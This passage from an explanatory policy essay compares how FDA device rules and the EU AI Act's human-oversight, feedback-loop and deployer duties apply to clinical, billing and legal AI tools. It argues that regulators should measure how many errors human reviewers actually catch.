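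Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. This is welcome, but awareness is a minimal requirement. In the experiment by Levy and colleagues, people who had accepted wrong suggestions still thought they had been thorough.

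Article 15(4) covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. The provider must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such feedback loop. This comes close to a legal duty to prevent error amplification. How far it reaches is uncertain, for two reasons:

- A supplier may retrain a model in its own laboratory and release a new version every month. On a narrow reading, no single version continues to learn, although each one trains on records that the last one influenced. The trade-finance system raises the opposite question, because its model never changes but its stored answers affect later ones.
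- The article refers to "biased" outputs. An error that repeatedly disadvantages one group of patients clearly qualifies, but an invented aspirin allergy may not.

The Act has its own version of a change control plan. Under Article 43(4), a provider can describe future changes to a learning system when it first shows that the system complies with the Act, and those changes do not require a new assessment.

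Article 26 requires deployers, such as hospitals, to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. The logs could help show how an error spread, but the Act does not specifically require them to record whether an expert answered before or after seeing the system's suggestion.

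None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026 because technical standards and national arrangements for assessing systems were late, as it explains in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review, and to systems embedded in products from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

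The same law weakened a separate duty to train staff. Organisations now only have to take measures to help staff learn about any AI system they use, and no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough.

The rules for medical devices may change again before 2028. In *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026), Taylor Wessing expects a pending revision of EU device law to settle how that law fits with the AI Act. According to the Petrie-Flom Center (2026), the European Commission's December 2025 proposal would exempt AI medical devices from the Act's high-risk requirements, although the Commission could add specific rules later.

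### Which document tools the rules cover

How the US and EU rules apply to a tool depends on what its developer intends it to do. The table shows how they probably apply to the main kinds of tool in earlier sections, with the hypothetical X-ray device for comparison.

| Tool | FDA device rules | AI Act high-risk rules |
|---|---|---|
| Software that drafts findings from X-rays | Covered | Covered |
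| Ambient scribe that only drafts a note | Probably not covered | Covered only if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment |
| Scribe that also recommends a diagnosis or treatment | Exempt if it meets the four conditions | Probably covered |
| Tool that suggests billing codes | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| Law firm's document search tool | Not covered | Not covered |

The FDA's decision-support guidance does not mention ambient scribes. Its closest example is software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a proposed summary with a recommended diagnosis. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against this software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This is because a professional should review, revise and finalise the summary. If the software read the image itself, it would be a device.

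A scribe analyses sound only to find out what people said. The FDA treats software that diagnoses bronchitis from the sound of a cough as a medical device, so a scribe that analysed a patient's voice for signs of illness would presumably be one too. A supplier could add such a feature in an ordinary software update, and the hospital might not realise that the product's legal status had changed.

In Europe, an AI scribe is high-risk if it counts as a medical device and device law requires an outside body to assess it. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually needs that assessment. A supplier that describes its product as a documentation aid has a good argument that the rules do not apply, even if doctors rely on its notes to make those decisions. The 2026 amendments also clarify that an AI feature is not a safety component merely because it is built into a regulated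 product. A feature intended only for convenience or efficiency does not qualify.

Billing tools are the clearest gap in these rules. In American law, the definition of a device excludes software for administrative work such as claims and billing. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing health insurance, but not choosing a hospital's diagnosis codes. Payment rules and audits still apply to the codes, but neither US device law nor the AI Act controls how a coding model learns from them. A wrong diagnosis code can also stay in a patient's record and affect later care, so the line between administrative and clinical software is less clear than these laws imply.

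The FDA has no authority over legal tools. The AI Act's high-risk list covers AI that helps a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, but not AI that a law firm uses to search its client's emails. Oversight of such searches has to come from lawyers' professional duties and the courts' discovery rules.

Under the FDA's guidance, software that gives recommendations to patients rather than professionals is a device, so Doctronic's chatbot does not qualify for the exemption. But the Associated Press reported that the FDA did not plan to intervene in Utah, so a regulator may not act even when the law covers a system.

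### False assurance and the case for an overseer

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviews 41 such policies and argues against relying on human oversight. He writes that the evidence suggests people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He also finds that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable, because officials can point to the human overseer instead of asking whether they should use the algorithm at all. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and submit both for public review.

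Later experiments mostly support Green on the first problem. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The interns in the CliniCoCo trial fit this pattern. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) tested oversight more directly in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*. About 1,400 professionals made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice and followed discriminatory advice as readily as fair advice.

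Overseers can also be blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" because the person nearest to the system absorbs responsibility, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. A doctor with 20 AI-drafted notes to sign at the end of a shift is in roughly that position.

An overseer who misses most errors can still be useful, particularly when the same error recurs. Suppose an update makes an AI scribe add the same false allergy to many patients' notes, and each clinician has a one in three chance of noticing it. Ordinary review stops only a third of these errors. But the chance that nobody notices any of the first ten is (2/3)¹⁰, or about 2%. If clinicians report what they find to a named person who can switch the scribe off, that person can prevent the rest. This works only if the clinicians don't all tend to miss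 the same errors.

That is a good reason to keep Article 26's requirement for overseers with real authority. Naming an overseer also gives patients and regulators someone to question, and the duty to stop using a risky system gives the overseer legal support against a manager who wants to keep it running. These requirements are compatible with Green's demand for evidence, since a hospital can appoint an overseer and still have to show that its reviewers catch enough errors.

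### What anyone must prove about the overseer

At present, the rules require much more evidence about the software than about the people who check it:

| Rule | Evidence required about the overseer |
|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | Usually none, though the FDA suggests considering whether a change needs testing with users |
| FDA decision-support exemption | That the professional has enough information to review a recommendation, with usability testing in some cases |
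| AI Act, Article 14 | That the system's design lets people oversee it effectively |
| AI Act, Article 26 | That overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support |

A hospital could comply with Article 26 of the EU AI Act with training certificates and a job description, even if its clinicians caught only a third of serious errors. A provider must declare how accurate its system is, but nobody has to declare the combined accuracy of the system and its reviewers, which is what matters to the patient.

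The EU could fix this before the rules apply through technical standards that define "effectively" in Article 14 as a measured result. Providers would then have to test reviewers on documents with known errors and report the share of errors the reviewers caught. For the X-ray device, the manufacturer would have radiologists sign reports drafted by the old and new versions, then count how many collapsed lungs were missing from the drafts and how many from the signed reports. The FDA could require the same comparison in a modification protocol without a change in the law.
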